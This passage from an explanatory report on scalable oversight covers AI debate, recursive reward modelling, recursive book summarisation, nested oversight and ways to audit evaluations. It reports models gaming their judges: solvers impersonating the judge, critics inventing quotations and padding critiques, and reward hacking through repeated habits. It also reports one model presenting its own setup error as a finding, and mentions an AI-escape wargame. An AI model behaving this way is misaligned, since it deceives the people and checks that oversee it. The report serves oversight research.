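In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as something to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can check whether both conditions hold before relying on debate.

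Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, which matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat it. The critic's first statement accounted for almost all of the gain, and further replies made no measurable difference. One good critique may therefore be enough for labelling outputs. Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on the labels.

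Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems and also act as the critic, while a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged the results. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them.

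With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The two-point gain at the peak is small. Avoiding the later decline matters more, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, it wrote increasingly long criticisms and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit each criticism to 50 to 150 words, which may also have stopped the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. Even a critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them, because it earned rewards only when the judge rejected the solution. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them.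 Letting the solver reply helped in that case, although it had made no difference with the stronger judge.

### Persuasive falsehoods

Training models to win arguments could make them better at misleading people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A judge facing such a system alone would be at a serious disadvantage.

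Irving and colleagues argue that a judge facing a deceptive debater has help from an opponent who is just as persuasive and gains by exposing the deception. Khan and colleagues provide some evidence for this, since selecting debaters for persuasiveness made judges more accurate. The risk of a judge being misled depends on how much more a persuasive style helps a false case than a true one.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only one side of a debate uses manipulative techniques. Two models argued over which suspect in a detective story was guilty. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, logical fallacies, length or an early framing that later evidence should have overturned. Each of 369 people read one debate. The manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side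 that used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges, so unfiltered attempts might have had a smaller effect. They also never let both sides use the same technique. Both sides could learn it in training, which might cancel the advantage. Verdicts might also then depend less on the evidence, which would weaken debate's training signal even if neither side gained overall.

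Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study used only four stories and kept the same speaking order for each story, so differences between the stories may explain some of this gap. Running each debate in both orders would show how much of it comes from speaking order, and would protect a real evaluation from the same bias.

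Some judges were less swayed by the manipulation. The 30% who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues do not conclude that telling people to pay more attention to evidence would work, because better judges may simply have done so already. It would be easy to test that instruction, and to test letting an opponent point out the manipulation.

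### Arguments too tangled for either side to expose

The example of the 1,000 claims assumed that the opponent knew which one was false. Barnes and colleagues found that this assumption can fail. A dishonest debater can make an argument so large that the honest debater is sure it contains a mistake but cannot find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. If the rules treat an argument as sound whenever nobody identifies a flaw, the dishonest debater wins. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that natural ways of breaking an argument into smaller claims run into the same problem.

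In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a different role for the opponent. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true, rather than having to find the false one. The prover can challenge an estimate as too high or too low.

Suppose the prover offers 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that every step holds is only 37%, so the conclusion is doubtful. To defend the conclusion, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are wrong, which is hard if the prover, like the estimator, doesn't know where the mistake is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation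 as its opponent uses.

The main assumption is that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly change the probability of its conclusion. The 1,000-step chain is unstable, because reducing the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9% makes a certain conclusion unlikely. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments, and an honest model has to find another route to the same conclusion, such as several independent lines of evidence, though there may not always be one. The UK AI Security Institute, where Irving now works, lists improving debate protocols as an open problem and considers all existing ones, including this one, insufficient in some way.

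### Judges who get the last step wrong

Even a perfect opponent can only show the judge which step to check, and the judge may still get it wrong. Irving and colleagues worried especially about people who reject a true claim because it conflicts with their beliefs.

A judge's average accuracy can hide how easily a dishonest debater can exploit the judge's errors. Suppose a judge evaluates 95% of individual steps correctly. Someone who picks a step at random gets a wrong verdict one time in 20. But a dishonest critic attacking a correct argument of 1,000 steps can look for one of the 50 that the judge would wrongly reject. Debate is efficient because the debaters choose what the judge checks, but that also lets a dishonest debater choose a step the judge will get wrong.

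Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. If they share a misconception, the vote is no better than one judge. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) therefore recommends juries with varied members.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The paper sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest while in use, and its work can tolerate some errors.

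The last condition means the judges do not have to be right every time. A research team can repeat a suspicious experiment, so an occasional false result may do little lasting harm. Someone who takes the wrong medicine because of one bad answer has no such protection, so a debate used for medication advice would need a much more reliable judge or a further check by a pharmacist.

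## Using recursive evaluation to judge outputs too large to check whole

Debate works well when a judge can settle a question by checking one disputed step, but some outputs have faults that don't show up in any single step. Every sentence of a novel can be fine while the plot never develops, and someone has to read the whole book to notice. In recursive evaluation, models do some of the reading and judging, and people also judge the quality of the models' help.

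### Models that help people judge other models

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, described a way to build this up in stages, which they called recursive reward modelling:

1. People rate a first model on a task they can judge unaided, and the developer uses a reward model fitted to those ratings to train it.
2. The first model helps people evaluate a second model, which is learning a harder task. The resulting ratings train the second model.
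3. The second model helps people evaluate a third, and so on.

One of their examples is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take people too long, so helper models summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so they can judge whether a helper has done it well.

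In a simpler case, one model proposes a plan and another names the plan's largest weakness. A person decides whether the weakness is real and how much it matters, and uses that to judge the plan. If the verdict is pass or fail, training pushes the first model towards a plan that the person would accept whatever weakness the second model named. A debate with one statement from each side has the same structure, so debate is a simple case of recursion.

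In both examples, one model produces the whole output and only the evaluation is split, whereas iterated amplification splits the task itself. A person breaks a question into smaller ones, copies of the current model answer them, the person combines the answers, and the model learns to give the combined answer directly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reports that this worked on five toy problems, but a hand-written program took the person's place, so the experiment did not test whether people can split real questions.

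Splitting a task can produce pieces that do not fit together. Splitting only the evaluation avoids that, but it can leave some aspect of the output unevaluated. Leike and colleagues warn that the split has to cover every aspect, because training may change a neglected one in any way. For example, if no helper evaluates originality, the result could be a novel with correct spelling and a clear plot copied from another book. They suggest having one model propose how to split the evaluation and another point out what the split omits. This reduces the risk, but the second model could also miss something.

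Recursive reward modelling also assumes that evaluating an output is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for a bare yes-or-no answer, since checking the answer can take as much work as finding it. They expect the assumption to hold again if the model has to explain its answer.

### Summarising books that the raters had not read

OpenAI tried a recursive method on a real task in 2021. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels, which averaged more than 100,000 words. The models could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so the system built each summary in levels:

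1. A program cut the book into passages of roughly 450 words, about 200 of them for an average book.
2. The model summarised each passage. It could also see summaries of earlier passages.
3. The program joined 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries, and the model summarised the result.
4. The process continued, usually for two more levels, until one summary covered the whole book.

Human raters wrote example summaries and compared pairs of model summaries, and the project used the comparisons to train a reward model. It split both the task and the evaluation into smaller parts. The model wrote each higher-level summary from lower-level ones, and a person could use those same lower-level summaries to judge the result without reading the book. On average, a rater took more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, which together was over 50 times as long as one of the smaller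 tasks.

The instructions gave raters a broad set of criteria: coverage, accuracy, coherence and, at higher levels, whether the summary described larger themes instead of listing events. But raters judged each summary only against the text the model had just summarised, which above the bottom level consisted of other summaries. A rater could therefore approve a summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake.

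To evaluate the final summaries, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020 and had two people read each one in full. The readers gave 6 out of 7 to just over 5% of the best model's summaries and 5 out of 7 to just over 15%. Some human-written summaries got the same scores, but on average the human ones were much better. The whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single level did when judged against their own inputs.

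### What was lost on the way up

Some final summaries left out the main point. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Others read like lists of events, or gave more space to the start of the book than to the rest.

Some summaries did not make sense as a whole. The novel *In an Instant* is about Finn, a girl who dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. One model's summary never mentioned Finn, said that the crash killed her best friend Mo, and later described Mo at a wedding. The summary scored 2 out of 7.

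Missing context caused other errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal.

A rater who knows the chapter can at least see a mistake like that. Details can also be lost even when every rater judges correctly. In a detective story, a muddy boot in chapter 3 may look trivial until the last chapter. A good summary of chapter 3 would leave it out, and a rater who had read only that chapter should approve. Nobody working from the summaries would then see the boot. Similarly, Wu and colleagues point out that small signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even though together they form a major theme.

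Recursion can bring back the problem of partial checks. The raters considered every important property of each part, but nobody involved in training compared the final summary with the book.

Another test suggests that information was lost near the top. Wu and colleagues had a separate model answer questions about stories using only the summaries. Its answers overlapped more with the reference answers when it used the joined summaries from one level below the top (a score of 21.0) than when it used the final summary (18.5). Some of this loss is unavoidable because the final summary is shorter.

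More training at the higher levels did not solve the problem. A model trained only on the opening passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on all levels, and the last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain this, but they found that raters agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Summaries got worse towards the top, so human judgement was probably least reliable at the levels closest to the final summary.

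Wu and colleagues say they would ideally have had raters judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries as an aid and consulting the original text when something looked wrong. They chose the simpler method partly because their models could not read enough text at once. Current models can read an entire novel, so they may not need to summarize it in levels, but a person who has not read the novel still needs help to judge the summary.

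### Critiques of critiques

Recursion can also apply to criticism. A person who can't check a proof may be able to check a critique of it or, if that is also too hard, a critique of the critique. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether each level is easier to check than the one below.

They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees to answer multiple-choice questions, with 64 questions in each of five subjects. At the first level, people answered unaided. At the next, they saw two other people's answers with the reasoning and gave their own. Further levels added two critiques of those answers, then two critiques of the critiques. People rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Two subjects went through all four levels:

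| What people saw besides the question | English: accuracy | Minutes | Confidence | Maths: accuracy | Minutes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.1% | 18.4 | 3.1 | 66.3% | 14.6 | 3.2 |
| Two answers | 58.1% | 17.0 | 3.3 | 82.5% | 14.6 | 3.9 |
| Also two critiques | 60.9% | 15.8 | 3.5 | 90.6% | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| Also two critiques of critiques | 67.2% | 14.2 | 3.8 | 93.8% | 14.1 | 4.0 |

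Accuracy and confidence rose at each level, and people at the top were slightly faster than people working alone. But these times include only the last person's work. Each judgement at the top also depends on work by six other people, and the total time for an English question is nearly two hours.

Much of the gain seems to come from this extra effort. Wen and colleagues compared each top-level judgement with a majority vote of seven people who had answered alone. The vote was right on 57.0% of the English questions and 85.9% of the maths questions, which accounts for 44% of the total improvement in English and 72% in maths. Votes among people at the middle levels, again with similar total effort, came closer to the top level's accuracy. The top level beat the best of these votes by 3.9 percentage points in English and 2.6 in maths, or about two questions out of 64. In the three subjects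 that stopped at critiques of answers, the top level beat the best comparable vote by between zero and 1.6 points.

People at the top level did more than count earlier votes, since a count of the six earlier answers was right only 60.2% of the time in English and 87.5% in maths. They also saw the reasoning behind those answers, which evidently helped. But they had more to read than anyone below them, so the experiment does not show that judging at a higher level is easier in itself. A fairer test would give one group critiques of critiques and another group the same amount of ordinary argument about the question.

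### When models write the lower levels

The method is more useful if models do everything except the final judgement, because people then spend time on only one level. Wen and colleagues tested this on harder questions with two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model. The table shows how often people were right.

| Questions and model | No help | Two model answers | Also two critiques | Also two critiques of critiques |
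|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Maths, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In 10 of the 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the model output they judged, by up to 8.6 points. This is encouraging because the models were better than these people at answering the questions directly. But most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers, and the last level lowered accuracy in three of the four rows. In their study of model judges, Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique provided nearly all the benefit.

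Wen and colleagues removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. This made the differences between levels easier to see, but it also removed the model's most consistent mistakes, the ones an evaluator most needs to catch. The researchers also did not compare these results with a majority vote of the model's answers.

Models did poorly when they handled every level themselves. When Qwen2.5-14B judged one right answer and one wrong one, it gave the right answer 55.5% of the time, and 52.3% of the time at the third level of critique. Choosing at random would give 50%. When both inputs were wrong, it recovered the right answer only 1.1% of the time at the first level and 1.3% at the third. Qwen2.5-14B is small and far behind current models, but the result shows how extra levels can pass a shared mistake upwards without correcting it.

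### How errors add up

Suppose an evaluation has five steps, each of which is right 95% of the time, and the final verdict is right only if all five steps are. If errors in the steps are independent, the chance of a right verdict is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate this way or whether training could be set up to dampen them.

The true figure may be higher than 77%. A confusing passage might cause errors at every level, and if all five steps failed on the same cases, the final verdict would be right 95% of the time. Later steps might also correct earlier ones. If each step after the first corrects half the errors passed to it and introduces errors into 5% of the cases that were right, the final verdict is right 91% of the time, and adding more steps barely lowers that figure.

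It may also be much lower. A developer might measure the 95% on clean inputs, but in use, each step receives the imperfect output of the step below. If this reduces the reliability of the last four steps to 85%, the chance that all five are right is about 50%. Wu's raters agreed less when they judged less coherent summaries, which is the kind of dependence on input quality that would cause this.

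These figures cover only the question that each step asks, and adding levels does not bring in a property that none of them checks.

### Using each model to oversee a stronger one

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a chain of models could keep control of a much stronger one. In what they call nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, then rated each model's skill in both roles on the Elo scale used in chess. A player with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of the time.

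They used these ratings to estimate the success of a whole chain, choosing the best number of steps for each game. The table gives results for a final model 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, as measured by user votes on Chatbot Arena.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out in discussion which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
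| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault inserted into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far more successful than the other games, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the others. Success rates fall further as the gap widens, although in debate they cannot fall much below 50%.

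The figures are rough. The models that Engels and colleagues tested were only 274 points apart, so a 400-point gap goes beyond their data. They also played each game as a single step, without human participants, and multiplied the estimated chances together. They acknowledge that dependence between real steps could make errors grow or shrink.

The formula still helps show when more steps are useful. Suppose the gap is 800 points, skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and an overseer beats an equally capable opponent 91% of the time.

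| Number of steps | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 10 | 23% |

Smaller steps are each safer, but more of them have to succeed, so four steps work better than one or ten. If the overseer has only an even chance against an equally capable opponent, a single step succeeds 1% of the time, and adding steps lowers that rate. Adding steps therefore helps only when the overseer already has an advantage.

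### Tests with people in 2026

Few researchers have tested recursive evaluation with people since then. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a machine-learning paper after reading and scrutinising the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed more closely because the shared critique directed them to the same points and away from others, so their agreement isn't evidence of better judgement. The AI found no faults in its own critique, although it had flagged several in critiques that people wrote independently.

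A more direct warning comes from Xu and colleagues' experiment, in which people could answer all the smaller questions without considering deception.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls for testing whether new methods help non-experts with hard-to-supervise tasks whose parts have related uncertainties. Such tasks would be closer to judging a large research project than multiple-choice questions are. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank recursive reward modelling against debate or step-by-step supervision for AI agents in real use. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

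### Conditions for using recursive evaluation

A designer should first ask whether the task can be split into parts that make sense by themselves. Six of Wu's 40 test books were nonfiction, and all six were among the 11 with the highest-rated model summaries. The sample is small, but the result is plausible because a chapter of history is more likely to make sense by itself than a chapter of a mystery.

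For a task that splits less cleanly, the designer can list the problems that someone who sees only one part would miss, then have someone with all the relevant pages check for them. In the contract of several thousand pages that Shah and colleagues describe, one lawyer might approve a limit on damages and another a list of exceptions, but only a lawyer who reads both clauses can see that the exceptions make the limit worthless. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a related way to train models to delegate work, by rewarding them for how much of the verified task the delegated work covers. The gains were largest when the parts depended on one another, though the experiments involved only models.

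People also need to judge the help they receive. In Wu's system, a person who doubted a fact in the final summary could often trace it down through the levels to the original passage. This does not work for an omission, because the summary contains nothing to trace. A person looking for omissions has to start from the source, for example by picking important passages and checking whether their content appears in the final summary. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests an automated version for large bodies of research, in which a model writes a condensed account and is scored on how well another model can use it to predict the original conclusions.

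Finally, someone has to be responsible for the whole output. Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modelling to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people directly below. They expect the user's share of the evaluation to shrink as levels are added, which would make it easier for everyone to assume that someone else has considered the final product. The person responsible should judge that product against its purpose, see the source as well as the helpers' reports, and be able to reject an output even if every part has passed.

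This takes a lot of reading time, but a developer can do it for a sample. In Wu and colleagues' study, readers spent roughly 1,000 hours reading 40 books, and their ratings showed how much worse the final summaries were than the scores at each level had suggested.

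## Testing whether an evaluation misses what matters

Wu and colleagues paid people to read the books their model had summarized, and discovered how weak the summaries were. When Menick and colleagues had raters judge GopherCite's supported answers without the quotations, they discovered how often those answers were untrue. Both teams compared their usual check with an evaluation that tested something different. A developer can plan such a comparison before training starts.

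### An audit in five steps

Suppose a developer wants to train a medical assistant on raters' verdicts about whether each claim in an answer is accurate. An audit of that check could go like this:

1. List the properties that matter. Ask pharmacists what a good answer needs, read users' complaints, and read a few dozen answers that passed the check. If some of those answers are bad for reasons that nobody listed, the list is too short.
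2. Keep some of the properties out of training, but measure them before and after. If accuracy improves while one of these gets worse, the check is doing damage.
3. Have a separate panel judge overall quality. The warning sign is a rising accuracy score from a model whose answers the panel likes less than the starting model's.
4. Plant known flaws in good answers and send them through the check. If raters pass the altered answers about as often as the originals, they cannot see that kind of flaw.
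5. Follow every score as optimisation increases. If the scores rise together and then separate, training has gone on too long.

A developer who cares about completeness would like to reward it in training rather than keep it out. They can do so and still test for it by dividing the rubric. If pharmacists write twelve items for the ibuprofen question, the developer can train on eight and test on the other four. If the share of items met rises from 60% to 85% on the eight but stays at 60% on the four, the model has learned those eight items without becoming more complete in general. A fall on the four would mean that training had displaced other useful content.

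A property also stops being a fair test once the developer uses it to choose between versions of the model, so it is worth saving a few properties to check only once, at the end.

The panel should consist of people who have not seen the rubric, since working through a rubric changes people's overall verdicts. They should read whole answers without knowing which model wrote them, and they need enough time and sources to look things up, or they will reward confident mistakes. Asking them to write a reason for each choice takes little effort, and reasons that match nothing in the rubric are a good way to find properties it is missing.

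### A tie on benchmarks and a gap in real work

The research group Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index. Epoch also gave six models, including these two, tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six met the standard on any task.

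Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the previous pair of models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items in the October round. Their index scores differed slightly, at 164 and 166, and Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics while Fable 5.1 led in software. The November pair's work differed greatly, even though their index scores were nearly equal.

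The index is a partial check, because benchmarks mostly cover tasks that are easy to grade. They can miss failures like one GPT-6 Astra made in a pilot experiment. It set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A rater who checked only whether the 22% figure was correct would have passed the report.

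A score of 65% does not mean that a model can do about two thirds of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of those outputs if an employee had submitted them, and that the models may have met mostly the easier items.

These tasks all come from one organisation, and the October round included only 11 of them (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The 17-point gap could well be larger or smaller for other work. But a manager choosing between the two models based on the index would have had no reason to expect any gap.

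### How many comparisons the panel needs

A panel that is too small will usually miss a moderate decline. Suppose training has lowered the model's true win rate against the starting model from 50% to 45%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this (the test's power), using the usual 5% level, at which a test raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. The number of independent comparisons needed is

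n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.45 × 0.55)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal quantiles for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The square roots are the standard deviations of a single verdict at win rates of 50% and 45%, and 0.05 is the fall in win rate. At WebGPT's rate of ten minutes per comparison, 780 comparisons would take 130 hours, a small addition to the 3,600 hours spent collecting WebGPT's comparisons.

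The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the size of the fall. Detecting a drop to 40% takes about 190 comparisons, while detecting a drop to 48% takes about 4,900. With 100 comparisons, the developer would have roughly a 17% chance of detecting the fall to 45%, so finding no significant decline with a panel of that size is very weak evidence that there was none.

People who read the same two answers tend to agree, so ten verdicts on each of 78 pairs provide less information than 780 independent comparisons. If verdicts on the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, the developer needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many verdicts, or about 2,200, to match those 780 comparisons. Adding more questions is usually a better use of the money than collecting more verdicts on each pair.

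Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A developer who tests ten versions of a harmless model at the 5% level has up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. A decline that persists from one version to the next deserves more attention than a single bad result.

### Planting flaws

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, planted flaws in answers to test language models that evaluate other models' answers. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer 500 prompts, then made 1,884 altered answers, each with a flaw from one of 22 categories, such as a wrong number, a missing fact, an instruction not followed or a calculation error. Another 516 answers had changes that should not have affected the score. Students checked the alterations by hand.

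The five evaluator models missed the drop in quality more than half the time on average. Some correctly described the flaw in their explanation but still gave the answer the same score as before. The evaluators did better with a reference answer to compare against. These models are now old, so the failure rate is out of date, but the method works equally well on current models and human raters.

The results need to be sorted by type of flaw. An accuracy check isn't designed to catch a kidney warning removed from an answer about ibuprofen, so the developer needs another check for omissions. But if the accuracy check passes a tenfold error in the dose, it is broken. The test also needs the harmless changes, because a rater who marks down everything will catch every planted flaw. Hosking and colleagues planted mismatched answers for a different purpose, to see whether irrelevance affected verdicts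 on accuracy.

Catching every flaw in a small planted set is only limited evidence that raters catch such flaws reliably. If raters catch all 30 planted omissions, they could still be missing about 10% of such omissions in general. They may also do worse on real flaws, which may be harder to notice than planted ones.

### Did the judge find the real error?

A rater can reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. If an answer gives the wrong dose and a rater fails it because it is badly written, the verdict is correct, but the same rater would pass that dose in a well-written answer. To detect this, the developer needs to know where the error is as well as whether there is one.

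In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built five collections of hard questions for this purpose. Four cover medicine, science, mathematics and programming, and the fifth mixes law, surgery and Lojban. Each question comes with long solutions, some correct and some flawed, and experts have marked or described the error in most of the flawed ones. In the medical exam set, models made the errors by themselves. Experts wrote the flawed science solutions, and models wrote the flawed mathematics ones.

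These annotations allow two separate scores. The first measures how well the judge tells correct solutions from flawed ones, using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The second is the share of flawed solutions for which the judge identified the same error as the expert. The table gives the best model's result on each measure, followed by that of human experts doing the same task.

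| Task | Correct or flawed (F1): model / expert | Found the right error: model / expert |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 / 0.55 | 80% / 34% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 / 0.94 | 82% / 85% |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 0.90 / 0.92 | 87% / 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 / 0.89 | 77% / 60% |
| Arguments with the right conclusion but faulty reasoning | not scored | 40% / 26% |

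On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at deciding whether a solution was flawed, but worse at finding the error. A developer who measured only the first skill would have missed this difference.

The task in the last row of the table most closely resembles a partial check that passes for the wrong reason, and everyone did badly at it. The poor results may be partly due to the test itself. The experts agreed so little that some of the arguments may not have a single identifiable flaw. A language model also decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which could favour certain ways of describing it.

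### Following the scores until they separate

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues used reward models fitted to human preferences to train a model to reply to patients as a counsellor and, separately, to write short stories. They also scored saved versions of the model on benchmarks not used in training. In the table, "late" means the average over the last quarter of training.

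| Task and training | Reward model's score, late | Benchmark, best version | Benchmark, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with added penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, with added penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When the reward model was used alone, its score kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and then fell. In both tasks, a developer who chose between the two methods by the reward model's score would have chosen the worse one.

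The counselling benchmark's five separate scores are more informative than their average. Between the peak and the end, four of them fell by 0.12 to 0.25 points. The fifth, which covers communication problems typical of AI, fell by 0.77 points, half of the total decline.

Before training anything, a developer can look for this pattern with best-of-n sampling. The panel compares a random answer with the one that scores highest on the check out of 4, then 16, then 64 samples. If the panel's preference for the highest-scoring answer grows and then shrinks as the number of samples increases, training on the check will probably produce the same rise and fall.

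### Searching for flaws that nobody listed

The penalties in that experiment came from a method called Dynalize, which looks for unlisted flaws while training is under way:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores.
2. It looks for undesirable habits among the responses that training is reinforcing, and may propose one new penalty if it finds the habit in responses to at least two different prompts.
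3. A smaller model checks every later response for each habit on the current list.
4. Each habit found lowers the reward by 0.5.
5. A penalty leaves the list once sampled responses stop triggering it.

In counselling, the method discovered 20 habits, some of which were trivial in a single reply and became a problem only when they spread to many. Without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In the story task, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A rubric written beforehand is unlikely to include either habit, and a rater who judges one response at a time can't see the repetition. A panel should therefore sometimes read twenty answers from the same model in a row.

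More than 90% of replies from the counselling model trained without penalties showed at least one of the 20 habits, and its replies averaged more than four. Replies from the model trained with penalties averaged fewer than two. Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits did not stop the model from finding ways to exploit it.

This kind of search is better suited to finding habits a model has picked up than information it leaves out. A model reading 32 answers about ibuprofen could easily detect that they all open the same way, but it would need medical knowledge to detect that they all omit the risk to the kidneys. Once the developer penalizes a habit during training, they need other measurements to judge the result, because the model has been trained to avoid that habit.

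### Sandwiching

All of these tests assume that someone can recognise a good output. When the available raters cannot, a developer can test the evaluation method on a task where experts can. Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment of this kind, known as sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts:

1. Choose a task on which the model knows more than the raters but experts can still judge the result reliably.
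2. Have the non-experts evaluate or improve the model's answers, using whatever help the method allows but no experts.
3. Have the experts score the outcome afterwards.

When non-experts have judged outputs on only one property, experts should score the same outputs on everything that matters. If non-experts with an AI fact-checker rank ten medical answers by factual accuracy, and pharmacists rank them very differently, the reasons for the difference show what the non-experts' check leaves out.

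In an early example from 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*). Researchers can also replace the non-experts with a weak model, which is much cheaper. Recchia and colleagues recommend several of their datasets for this because they found a weak model, a stronger model and a reference better than both on the same task. Results with a weak model may not apply to people, who make different mistakes.

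### Comparing a method with trusting the model

An evaluation method can make people much more accurate and still leave them less accurate than the model alone. Suppose non-experts are right 55% of the time, the model 75%, non-experts using the method 72%, and experts 90%. The method raises non-experts' accuracy by 17 points, but they would score three points higher still by accepting every answer from the model. The confirmation bias study had a similar result.

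A useful summary is the share of the distance between the model and the experts that a method covers:

share covered = (method's accuracy − model's accuracy) / (experts' accuracy − model's accuracy)

For the method above, this is (72 − 75) / (90 − 75), or −20%. A method with 81% accuracy would score 40%.

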